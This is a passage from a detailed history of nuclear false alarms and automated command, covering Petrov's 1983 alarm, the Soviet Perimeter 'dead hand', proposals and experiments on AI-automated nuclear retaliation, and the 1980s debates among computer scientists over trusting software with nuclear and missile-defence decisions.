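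Podvig bases his argument partly on the limits of the equipment. The satellites covered only the continental United States and could not detect missiles launched from submarines at sea, and the radars had the gaps already mentioned. A country that meant to launch on warning would have needed better coverage. Podvig adds that Soviet planners expected hours or days of rising tension before a war, which would give them time to make their forces harder to destroy. They therefore had less need than American planners assumed to fire within minutes of an alarm.

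When campaigners honoured Petrov in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would even consider using nuclear weapons based on data from a single system. The mission had an obvious interest in presenting Soviet command as safe, but its description agrees with Podvig's.

Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, disagreed. He thought that if Soviet leaders had been told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide, they would have chosen to retaliate. He called the alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Chatham House writes that the alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear war, but also that the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack, not on warning.

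Podvig's position seems to have hardened. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous" and described the arrangements for authorising a launch as unclear. In 2002 he wrote that the system had "almost generated a serious false alarm", which suggests that the alarm never became official.

Extra layers of command do not always catch a mistake. On 1 September, less than four weeks earlier, Soviet air defence controllers confused a Korean airliner with an American reconnaissance aircraft that had been in the same area. A fighter pilot following the airliner reported flashing lights, but nobody on the ground reconsidered. He was ordered to fire and shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. The comparison is limited, because that decision concerned one aircraft and a nuclear launch would have needed the political leadership. But Podvig's confidence that someone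 above Petrov would have spotted the error depends on officers in the same service that shot down the airliner.

If Petrov had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have checked the radars, found nothing, and had reason to doubt him within about 15 minutes. Meanwhile, the General Staff might have issued the preliminary command and raised the readiness of its forces, and American commanders might have noticed and raised their own alert. This escalation seems a more realistic danger than an immediate launch. The danger would have been greater if Andropov, who was seriously ill and afraid of a first strike, had doubted that he would survive to give an order later.

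A report from Petrov probably would not have led to a missile launch that night, and Podvig has the stronger case on this narrow question. However, nobody can show how Soviet leaders would have behaved, because no alarm is known to have tested them in that way. Petrov did not know how they would respond either. Podvig still admires the "courage and guts" it took to contradict a computer the Soviet military was so proud of.

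Much of what is publicly known about the night comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. Podvig sees no reason to doubt his account of events, and Votintsev confirmed that Petrov had acted correctly. Petrov said he had simply been doing his job. He also thought his colleagues would have reported an attack, because they were professional soldiers without his civilian training. That is harder to accept without other evidence. Blair, who had met him, likewise believed that Petrov was unusual in not accepting a computer's assessment as final. But according to Podvig, false alarms were fairly common and officers had procedures for checking them. If so, another officer might well have reached the same conclusion.

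### Putin's example and Petrov's reasons as a program

On 1 October 2026 Vladimir Putin told Petrov's story at the Valdai forum, an annual meeting of foreign-policy specialists in Russia. *Путин напомнил о подвиге ракетчика Петрова, спасшего мир от ядерной войны* (2026), a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes the speech. Putin argued that people are slower than machines but have intuition and can make decisions that are not obvious. He said that "any algorithm" would have classified the signal as an unambiguous reason for a retaliatory strike, and that "everything could have turned out quite differently" if artificial intelligence had been in Petrov's place.

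Russian state media made the claim stronger. Mamrov (2026) reported in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова* that Putin said no artificial intelligence could have found the error. Mamrov also wrote that Petrov had decided not to start the procedure for a retaliatory strike, though Petrov had no authority to start it. That evening the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta retold the story of the alarm in *На грани ядерной войны* (2026), together with that of an American false alarm in January 2018. In 2006 Russian diplomats had insisted that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. By 2026 Putin was using the heroic version of Petrov's story to warn about AI. Some critics think this version teaches the wrong lesson about human supervision.

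Putin's claim about "any algorithm" is true of the one running in 1983, which classified sunlight as an attack, but not of every algorithm, because engineers could have written most of Petrov's reasons into the software. A program can count the launches, check whether they all come from one base, give less weight to a new sensor with a record of faults, and wait until the radars should be able to detect the missiles. Even his suspicion of the top reliability grade could become a rule, if the programmers knew which conditions made that grade impossible. Chatham House accepts that programmers could include factors such as the number of missiles, but doubts that they could foresee every situation.

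The earlier example with invented numbers shows how such a program might work. In the crisis, one alarm from one sensor implied about a 27% chance of a real attack. Now let the program also consider how many missiles the sensor reports. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five, while half of all false alarms would show five or fewer. The odds of an attack then fall by a factor of

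$$\frac{0.01}{0.5}=\frac{1}{50}$$

and the chance that the alarm is real drops from 27% to about 0.7%. The program needs no intuition to reach Petrov's answer, and no knowledge of clouds. It needs only the assumption he had learned in training, that an American attack would be massive.

The designers could have made the program treat a handful of launches as a probable fault. Such a rule would also have suited Soviet doctrine. Podvig confirms that the system's main task was to detect a massive attack, and the rule would have interfered little with that.

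The rule would fail if a real attack began with only a few missiles, fired to blind the radars or kill the leadership. A program that had learned to dismiss small attacks would dismiss that one as well, and Petrov would have made the same mistake for the same reason. The rule also would not have helped if the sunlight had produced 200 false launches instead of five. Petrov would then have lost his best argument too, and would have had to rely on his distrust of the computer and on radars that could not yet have detected anything.

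## From 1985: the Soviet Perimeter system and later proposals for automatic retaliation

Perimeter, nicknamed the "dead hand", was a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. It went on duty in January 1985, according to *System "Perimeter"*, an article on the Russian military-affairs site Military Review. Its sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so sunlight on clouds could not have set them off as it had the Oko satellites.

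Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. His newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a test on 13 November 1984. From a mock war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a rocket at Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. The rocket took off and relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 then launched and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and the test at first seemed unremarkable.

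### From activation to launch

The most careful public description is in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a reference book that Pavel Podvig edited. It draws heavily on a book by Blair, so where the two agree they are not independent confirmation. Together they give these steps:

1. In a crisis, the Soviet leader authorised a command centre in advance to retaliate if the leadership fell silent. Blair adds that the activating message carried part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
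2. Seismic and other detectors had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. Equipment had to confirm that the command centre had lost contact with the leader.
4. A small crew in a protected bunker then carried out the launch procedure for the command rockets, which held radio transmitters.
5. The rockets flew over the missile fields, broadcasting the launch order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes.
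6. Missiles in silos could receive the signal and launch without their crews. Submarines and bombers could probably receive it too, directly or through relay stations.

The American Bomb Alarm System of the 1960s had used the same two signs of attack, lost communications and nuclear explosions. Because Perimeter required both, a relay station failure like the one in 1961 could not have triggered it by itself.

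### How much of it was automatic

Machines registered the explosions, checked the communications and finally fired the silo missiles. Accounts differ on the crew's role. Blair wrote that the crew was there for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the command rockets launch only on a human order from the central command centre or a reserve one. The National Security Archive likewise describes a few people deep underground who could launch the rockets once the conditions had been met.

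The disagreement is about whether the crew could refuse to launch, which would have kept a human in the loop, or had orders to complete a checklist, which would have made them more like part of the mechanism. Even a crew with discretion would have had little information, since they would have been cut off from their leaders and dependent on the instruments that had just reported the explosions.

Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version. After the first signs of an attack, the leader would have started a program with a time limit, and the command rockets would have launched by themselves if no order to stop arrived in time. The leader could have cancelled retaliation if the warning turned out to be false. But a leader who was alive and had lost contact could not have cancelled it, and the planners feared that nobody would be able to stop the program. By all indications, the Soviet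 Union never deployed this version, although many retellings describe it.

Perimeter probably survives in some form, but outsiders do not know how the current version divides the work between machines and people. Military Review reports that a modernised version was on duty from December 1990 until June 1995. The chapter in Podvig's book, from the early 2000s, treats the system as a reserve communication channel that still existed. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter was on combat duty. The Moscow Times' *Putin announces nuclear attack proof command post* (2020) mentions Perimeter only as a system that earlier reports had identified.

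### American rockets and delegated authority

The United States had command rockets two decades earlier. From the early 1960s until 1991, the Air Force's Emergency Rocket Communications System included a few missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The later ones were Minuteman missiles in Missouri. When a crew received the order, they recorded a launch message in the transmitter and fired the rocket, which broadcast the message to bomber and missile crews. No sensor could start this process. The crews who heard the broadcast had to check it and launch their own weapons, whereas a Soviet command rocket could fire a silo missile directly.

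From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American presidents prepared for the possible loss of the national leadership by delegating authority to military commanders. Blair wrote in 1993 that these commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were almost the same as Perimeter's, but a commander, rather than a machine, judged whether they were met.

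According to Blair (2014), delegating launch authority in this way was "anathema" to the centralised Soviet political system, so its leaders dug deep bunkers and built the dead hand. But if the bunker crew really could decide whether to launch, Perimeter also delegated that authority, and the machines served to keep the crew from using it too early.

### Whether assured retaliation makes leaders more patient

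Two Soviet veterans, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. They said that a leader who knew retaliation would follow in any case did not have to launch on an uncertain warning. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". WarfareSims' blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's article in Wired.

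A calculation with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Let *q* be the chance that a warning is real, and *r* the chance that retaliation will still succeed if the leader waits for the explosions. Suppose the leader thinks that failing to retaliate would be exactly as bad as starting a war by mistake, and that a launch on warning would certainly succeed. The leader will then prefer to launch at once if

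$$q(1-r)>1-q,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If waiting leaves a 10% chance of retaliating, the leader launches whenever the chance of a real attack is above 53%. If Perimeter raises the chance of retaliating to 90%, the leader launches only when the chance of a real attack is above 91%. In the earlier example of two sensors that sometimes shared a fault, their joint alarm in a crisis meant a 78% chance of attack. The leader would launch on that alarm without Perimeter but wait with it.

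A leader who thought a mistaken war ten times worse than failing to retaliate would wait at 78% in either case. Perimeter would not make that leader more patient, and it would add the risk of an accidental launch. The veterans' argument therefore depends on some Soviet leaders having been eager to retaliate, which is presumably why Zheleznyakov spoke of hotheads.

It is also unclear whether Perimeter changed Soviet policy. Blair wrote in 2014 that the Soviets adopted launch on warning as well, and the chapter in Podvig's book lists it among their main options. The military evidently did not think Perimeter made this option unnecessary, though keeping it does not prove that they would have used it on a doubtful alarm.

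The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter to the Americans, so the system could not deter them. The objection that a secret doomsday machine cannot deter anyone comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove* and supplies the title of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009). But secrecy did not weaken the restraining effect on Soviet leaders that the veterans described, because those leaders knew about the system.

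The risk of an accident is harder to judge. Blair called it "impossible to know" but thought it clearly rose in a nuclear crisis, when the leadership would be most likely to activate the system. The two automatic checks were not fully independent, because a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, could have triggered the detectors and cut the lines to the leadership at the same time. In such a common-cause failure, only the crew could have prevented a launch.

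### The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, suggested that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving a president less time to respond. An enemy might therefore hope to destroy the command system before anyone gave an order, and they argued that an automatic system would remove that hope by guaranteeing retaliation. They have since repeated the proposal.

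*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) assessed each of the Russian weapons. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can attack ports but cannot reach a command centre in Nebraska. O'Brien conceded that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but said they have been one for decades.

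O'Brien's answer about the cruise missiles is the weakest of these, since an old danger can still be serious. The declassified American studies that Blair discussed in 2014 all found that a few Soviet weapons could kill the leadership and destroy the means of sending orders. But Lowther and McGiffin would also have to show that automation was the best remedy. O'Brien listed simpler ones, including mobile command posts, air-to-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed letters of instruction for submarine commanders, which Britain already uses.

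O'Brien also doubted that the system could work. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed to the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, but in Go the position of every stone is certain. In a war the enemy would feed false data to the sensors and destroy many of them. It would be dangerous for the system to retaliate whenever it lost data, but if it ignored the loss, it might fail to respond to the attack it was built for. Computers have become far more capable since 2019, but they still cannot get data from destroyed sensors.

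O'Brien did want automation in intelligence analysis. In 1962 the CIA photographed a Soviet ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Its analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended. If software had linked them sooner, American leaders would have known that an invasion might meet nuclear weapons.

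The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) raised the problem of automation bias, citing a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards wrongly remembered having seen such evidence. Automation bias cannot affect a system with no people in it, so the finding is mainly an argument against the compromise of having an officer approve the computer's decision. Perimeter's crew may have had that role.

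### Automated threats and British politicians

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence, whereas the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked in *Out of the Loop* whether an aggressor could use it for blackmail. The final version appeared in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*.

A threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to make credible, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up the chance to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. Nikita Khrushchev made a similar threat in 1959, during the dispute over Berlin, when he warned an American visitor that Soviet rockets would "fire automatically", although he had no such system.

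Schwartz and Horowitz asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile or strike aircraft. Western intelligence confirms that this system is on.

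Members of the public each judged one of these versions. The second study removed a sentence stating outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and the corresponding sentence in the other version. The third study used this milder wording with members of Parliament (MPs), who saw both versions in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
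|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO acted? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Did it make respondents less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | No significant effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant effect (28.2% against 26.3%) |

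In the first study, 20% of the public strongly opposed defying Putin when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Among 117 MPs, a difference of nine points amounts to only ten or eleven people.

The studies do not consistently support the theory that people give way because they find an automated threat more believable. Only the first study, which used the strongest wording, found that people were both more likely to believe the automated threat and more willing to give way. In the second, the public believed the automated threat more but was not significantly more willing to give way. The MPs were more willing to give way but did not believe the threat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when dealing with a computer, or thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment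 did not test these possible explanations.

Automation also had less effect than making the nuclear threat explicit. All the MPs had first read a version in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. An explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control moved them 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale, and automation moved them another 0.18.

The two political scientists restated their case in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), where they called the changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest" and thought most leaders unlikely to automate a launch. They gave more attention to bluffing. A government could claim to have such a system without building one, and would struggle to prove that a real one existed, because showing the code to an enemy might reveal its weaknesses. They argued that even a doubtful claim might frighten an opponent into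 backing down. However, respondents in their experiments had read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system, so the results do not show how people would react to a doubtful claim.

Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build such systems. They want governments to threaten sanctions against any state that does, rehearse their responses, and negotiate a ban, although they admit a ban might be impossible to verify. Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to human control.

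An automated threat of this kind would be far more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the imagined Russian system would respond to a warning that NATO had used conventional weapons. A false alarm like the one in 1983 could set it off.

### A crisis game in which players automated their forces

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, found that people may also turn to automation without wanting to blackmail anyone. They ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams of four to six, at universities, military colleges and elsewhere in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

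The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons for a time, and whether the team learned that the enemy had the same weapon against them. Some teams faced only one of these conditions, while others faced both or neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
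|---|---|---|
| Had the cyberweapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Had the cyberweapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams that were vulnerable but had no cyberweapon struck first, although many strategists had expected such teams to do so before they lost control of their weapons. Many of their players said the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear use. Teams with a cyberweapon were more aggressive, apparently because they trusted it too much. The percentages for nuclear use are based on only about ten teams, so the exact differences between groups deserve little weight.

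But many vulnerable teams looked for ways to retaliate without their command system, by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or automating the launch. Schneider and colleagues do not say how many. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would have announced that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A third told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy about this order.

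Under the third team's plan, a cyberattack by an opponent who behaved like the other players would have started a nuclear war. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had only the cyberweapon used it against the enemy's command system, as did 92% of those that had it and were also vulnerable. Many thought it less likely to escalate the crisis than an air strike.

The players faced no live opponent, and only 16% claimed nuclear expertise, so the game is weak evidence of how often real governments would make these choices. It is better evidence of why they might, since the players who automated their forces were trying to preserve their ability to retaliate, as Perimeter's designers had been.

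Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that an attacker cannot be sure of disabling the network. Schneider's later paper, *Cyber operations and nuclear stability*, argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network efficient but can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation. The Soviet Union had concentrated launch authority in a few leaders, and built Perimeter because an enemy could kill them.

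## 1983 to 1991: computer scientists dispute whether software can be trusted with nuclear decisions

While Soviet engineers secretly tested Perimeter, American computer scientists argued publicly about whether to trust software with nuclear decisions. Several of the critics worked with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaigning group. Their opponents included John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence. Much of the dispute was about what engineers can know about a program they cannot test under real conditions.

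### What the Pentagon was planning

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), was to use several layers of defences to shoot down Soviet missiles. The first layer had to act within about 90 seconds of launch, while the missiles' engines were still burning. Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, pointed out that this left people almost no role in the decision. A Pentagon study team estimated that the software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code, which would make it the most complex ever written.

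In the same year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, proposed Strategic Computing, a five-year, $600 million programme in microelectronics and artificial intelligence. DARPA planned a robot vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system that would monitor reports, suggest courses of action and send out orders. The programme ran for about ten years without producing the general machine intelligence its founders had hoped for.

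Some planners also expected artificial intelligence to solve SDI's software problems. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said that "a human programmer can't do this", and that new artificial intelligence systems would write and debug the software. His remark appears in the *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an early e-mail digest about computer failures.

Officials were also speaking more openly about launch on warning. The Reagan administration had decided to put its new MX missiles in existing silos, where Soviet missiles could destroy them. In May 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the MX would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". They refused to say whether they meant to launch it on warning instead.

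Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the Pentagon, had proposed a system for launching missiles on warning of an attack, to be switched on if American submarines ever became vulnerable. If several infrared satellites reported a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 missiles unarmed and arm them in flight by coded command. The president would only have to judge whether the attack was real, because planners would have settled everything else beforehand.

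### Borning on failures that only use reveals

Garwin had calculated the risk that stray signals would imitate the launch code. Even if a thousand arrived every minute, he wrote, accidental firing would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but objected that it covered only one possible failure. Garwin's system would launch on satellite data alone, without waiting for independent confirmation from radar. Soviet officers might also retaliate when they saw 50 missiles coming, since they could not tell that the warheads were unarmed.

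Borning thought that calculations like Garwin's miss the failures nobody has imagined. Parts break, as the chip at NORAD did in 1980. Programmers and operators make mistakes, and designers leave things out of specifications. Measures meant to prevent failures can also cause them. The first space shuttle carried four main computers running the same program, with a fifth as a backup. Using several computers meant keeping them in step, and a correction to an earlier timing fault had created a 1-in-67 chance that they would start out of step. This delayed the first launch at the last minute.

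Borning cited an estimate that 20 to 50% of corrections to a program introduce a new error. If each correction does so with probability *p*, removing *N* errors takes on average

$$\frac{N}{1-p}$$

corrections. A program with 100 errors therefore needs between 125 and 200 corrections, provided that somebody notices every error, including the new ones.

People usually notice faults by using the system. NORAD's computers ran every day, so its staff had plenty of practice with ordinary faults. But the United States and the Soviet Union had never both been on high alert with their modern command systems, and no alarm had ever reached the highest level of conference. Borning concluded that nobody could fully test these systems without repeated crises.

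Statistics show how much testing would be necessary. If a system fails in a fraction *f* of battles, the chance that it survives *n* realistic trials is

$$(1-f)^n$$

Engineers would need about 300 trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a missile defence system fails in fewer than one battle in 100, and each trial would be a nuclear war.

Borning was particularly worried about several small errors arriving together in a crisis, and took an example from the political scientist Paul Bracken. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that this might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a single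 massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

The four reports had separate, harmless causes, but together they looked like the start of a war. The Pentagon wanted software to merge such reports, and Borning feared that merging them this way would leave people less time to check them.

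Borning thought the serious danger of war came from a computer fault during a crisis, when each side's alerts might provoke alerts by the other. He thought an isolated fault in calm times was probably not a primary risk.

### Smith on the missing moon

Some researchers hoped mathematical proof could make up for the lack of testing. Engineers can write a specification, which describes in a formal language what a program should do, and sometimes prove that the program will always satisfy it. Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox and Stanford University, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that even a perfect proof would not show that a program will do what people want. He wrote the paper for a doctors' conference in Budapest on nuclear war.

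Smith argues that designers begin with what he calls a model, a simplified picture of the world that includes only the features they decide matter for the task. They then write both the specification and the program in the model's terms. The proof establishes that the program agrees with the specification, but not that the model agrees with the world. Smith therefore proposed calling what the proof shows "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

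One of his examples is a program that has to find two numbers, *A* and *B*, whose product is a given number *C*. The programmer proves that it always does so, enters 14, and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification because nothing in it ruled out 1. If the programmer then rules out 1, the next version may return −1 and −14.

The false alarm at Thule in 1960, when the radar picked up the rising moon, was the same kind of failure with much more at stake. If the specification had been "report any object that crosses both radar beams", the program could have satisfied it, and a mathematician could have proved that it did, but the moon would still have caused an alarm. The moon was missing from the model, so it would also have been missing from the specification and the proof.

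Designers can easily add the moon once somebody has thought of it, but they cannot list everything they have overlooked. Partial knowledge may not be enough either. The designers of the Soviet Oko system knew about reflected sunlight, but it still seems to have triggered a false alarm from their computer in 1983. A simulation has the same weakness as a proof, because its programmers include only what they have thought of.

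Smith applied the argument to people too. Human reasoning also relies on simplified models, so he thought a person given a few seconds to decide on a nuclear launch should worry us for much the same reasons as a computer would. The officers at NORAD in 1960 had minutes, which gave them time to ask where Khrushchev was. Smith suggested that treaties might look for ways to slow weapons down.

Thompson extended the argument to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and concluded that automatic launch on warning could never be reliable: "Not now, not in five years, not ever." This is a little too strong, because Smith's argument rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often a system will fail, and people fail as well. Automatic landing systems also have incomplete models, and airlines use them because engineers can learn from thousands of landings.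 Thompson's better point is that launch on warning offers no such practice, since a single mistake could leave nobody to correct the program.

### Parnas leaves the missile-defence panel

On 28 June 1985 David Parnas, a prominent software engineer, resigned from the panel advising the SDI office on computing for battle management. He was an awkward opponent for the office because he had worked for the Navy for years and still did. He told the New York Times (1985) that he had no "objections to weapons development in general". He enclosed eight short essays with his resignation, and these were later published together.

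Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began with why software is less reliable than bridges or radios. In most traditional engineering a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. Software offers no such assurance, because a single changed digit can send a program down a completely different path. Nor can engineers test every case. A program that depends on just 100 yes-or-no conditions has

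$$2^{100}\approx 1.3\times 10^{30}$$

possible combinations. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

Programmers get software to work by trial and error. Parnas described the Navy flying them out to ships by helicopter to fix programs, and debugging notes written on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. SDI could not rely on such repairs, because the battle would be over before anyone could make them. Its designers would not know how Soviet decoys would behave or which satellites would survive to do the computing. They also could not work out the heaviest load the computers would have to keep up with.

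Better methods would help, but Parnas had learned from experience that they would do so slowly. In 1977 he had begun rebuilding a Navy program with the best academic techniques. The project was expected to take two to four years but was still going on in 1985. "I am not a modest man," he wrote, but he said he could not build the SDI software even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 more years of research to change this.

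Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence to help either. Programmers built the expert systems of the time by trial and error, adding a rule for each case the old rules had missed, until nobody could predict how the program would behave. They also needed a human expert to copy, and Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

Parts of these arguments are out of date. Modern systems learn from data without an expert writing down rules, and computers can now check proofs far longer than the ones Parnas had seen, which covered programs of well under 500 lines. But a learning system would still need realistic examples of a Soviet attack, and longer proofs do not resolve Smith's objection about the model. Parnas had also raised this objection, writing that without a specification he could trust, he would not know what a proof meant.

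### The replies

McCarthy objected that Parnas and his allies were claiming an authority they did not have. In a message that RISKS Forum reprinted, he wrote that no accepted principle of computer science shows that a particular, mathematically possible program cannot be written and debugged. He suspected that the critics opposed SDI for political reasons and had gone looking for arguments. Parnas answered that McCarthy had criticised a paper without reading it. Parnas had claimed that engineers could not *know* that the program worked, even if they managed to write one that did. McCarthy was right to reject the stronger claim, reported in some newspapers, that a working program could not be written, but his objection does not address what Parnas had claimed.

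Martin Moore, a software analyst in Florida, offered a counterexample. He had written most of the software for the central computer that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. Nobody could fully test the system without deliberately blowing up a rocket. If the computer failed to act, a rocket could fall on a city, and if it acted wrongly, it could destroy a manned space shuttle. Moore nevertheless considered the risk acceptably low. His example shows that engineers sometimes have good reason to trust a system they have not fully tested. But the engineers at Cape Canaveral knew the rockets and the range, and no enemy was trying to deceive their computer.

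The panel that Parnas had left, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, took his criticisms seriously. The computer scientist Jim Horning spent a day with its members in August 1985 and reported that they were neither crazies nor fools. They agreed that existing methods could not produce the software described in the Pentagon's earlier study, so they hoped to change the problem. Horning heard suggestions that a fault would do little harm if a satellite could restart itself and quickly rebuild its picture of the battle, and that the system might not have to work because it only needed to deter an attack. Someone proposed running the software in orbit for five or ten years before adding weapons, but that would not have tested it in battle.

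The Eastport Study Group's report, dated December 1985, recommended designing the battle management software and the whole defence together. The group wanted a loosely linked system, in which each battle station could largely act by itself, instead of one that depended on tight central coordination. This would have made each station's software easier to connect to the rest, and the stations could have kept fighting if a headquarters was lost.

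Borning, drawing on Parnas, raised two objections. A station that acts alone has to perform all the functions of the whole system, so its program remains complex. Stations would also still affect each other. They would have to share data to track missiles and pick out decoys, and the noise from a warhead destroyed by one station could blind another's sensors. Nobody could study these effects properly outside a battle.

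If the stations run the same software, they can also share a common-cause failure, as an invented example shows. Let three layers of defence each stop 90% of the warheads that reach them. If they fail independently, ten warheads out of 10,000 get through. Now add a one-in-ten chance that a shared fault disables all three layers. The average number that get through becomes

$$0.9\times 10+0.1\times 10{,}000=1{,}009$$

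A loose design would probably have made SDI easier to build, but it did not solve the problem of knowing whether it would work.

Defenders of computerised command could also point to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, in which people had caught the errors. Borning agreed that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles, because procedures had given people time to notice that a computer was wrong. SDI's first layer, however, would have allowed people about 90 seconds. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, suggested putting important parts under automatic control only in a crisis, to avoid accidents in peacetime, but Borning replied that a crisis was the worst possible time for an accident.

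Congress asked its advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment whether anyone could meet SDI's software requirements. In May 1988 the office reported a significant probability that software problems would make the defence fail catastrophically. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported the programme, called this assessment incorrect. The United States never deployed the defence that Reagan had described, so its software was never tested in battle.

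### Johnson's lawsuit against launch on warning

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London living in California, sued Weinberger on 29 February 1984, after the United States deployed cruise missiles in Britain. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility advised him. Johnson asked the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional in peacetime. He argued that the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and that a launch on a false alarm would start a war before Congress could meet. He also argued that a president with only minutes to respond would in effect delegate his own decision to a computer.

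A district court dismissed the case in July 1984 without deciding whether Johnson was right. It treated the matter as a political question, which American courts leave to Congress and the president. Three judges heard Johnson's appeal in San Francisco a year later.

The Ninth Circuit's transcript, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), shows that the judges pressed both lawyers hard. John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether the case belonged in court, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", an infamous pro-slavery ruling. He argued that presidents may order limited military action without a declaration of war. Asked whether launching nuclear missiles would be limited, he replied that it would be limited in time, and the court said it would be "very limited in time for everyone".

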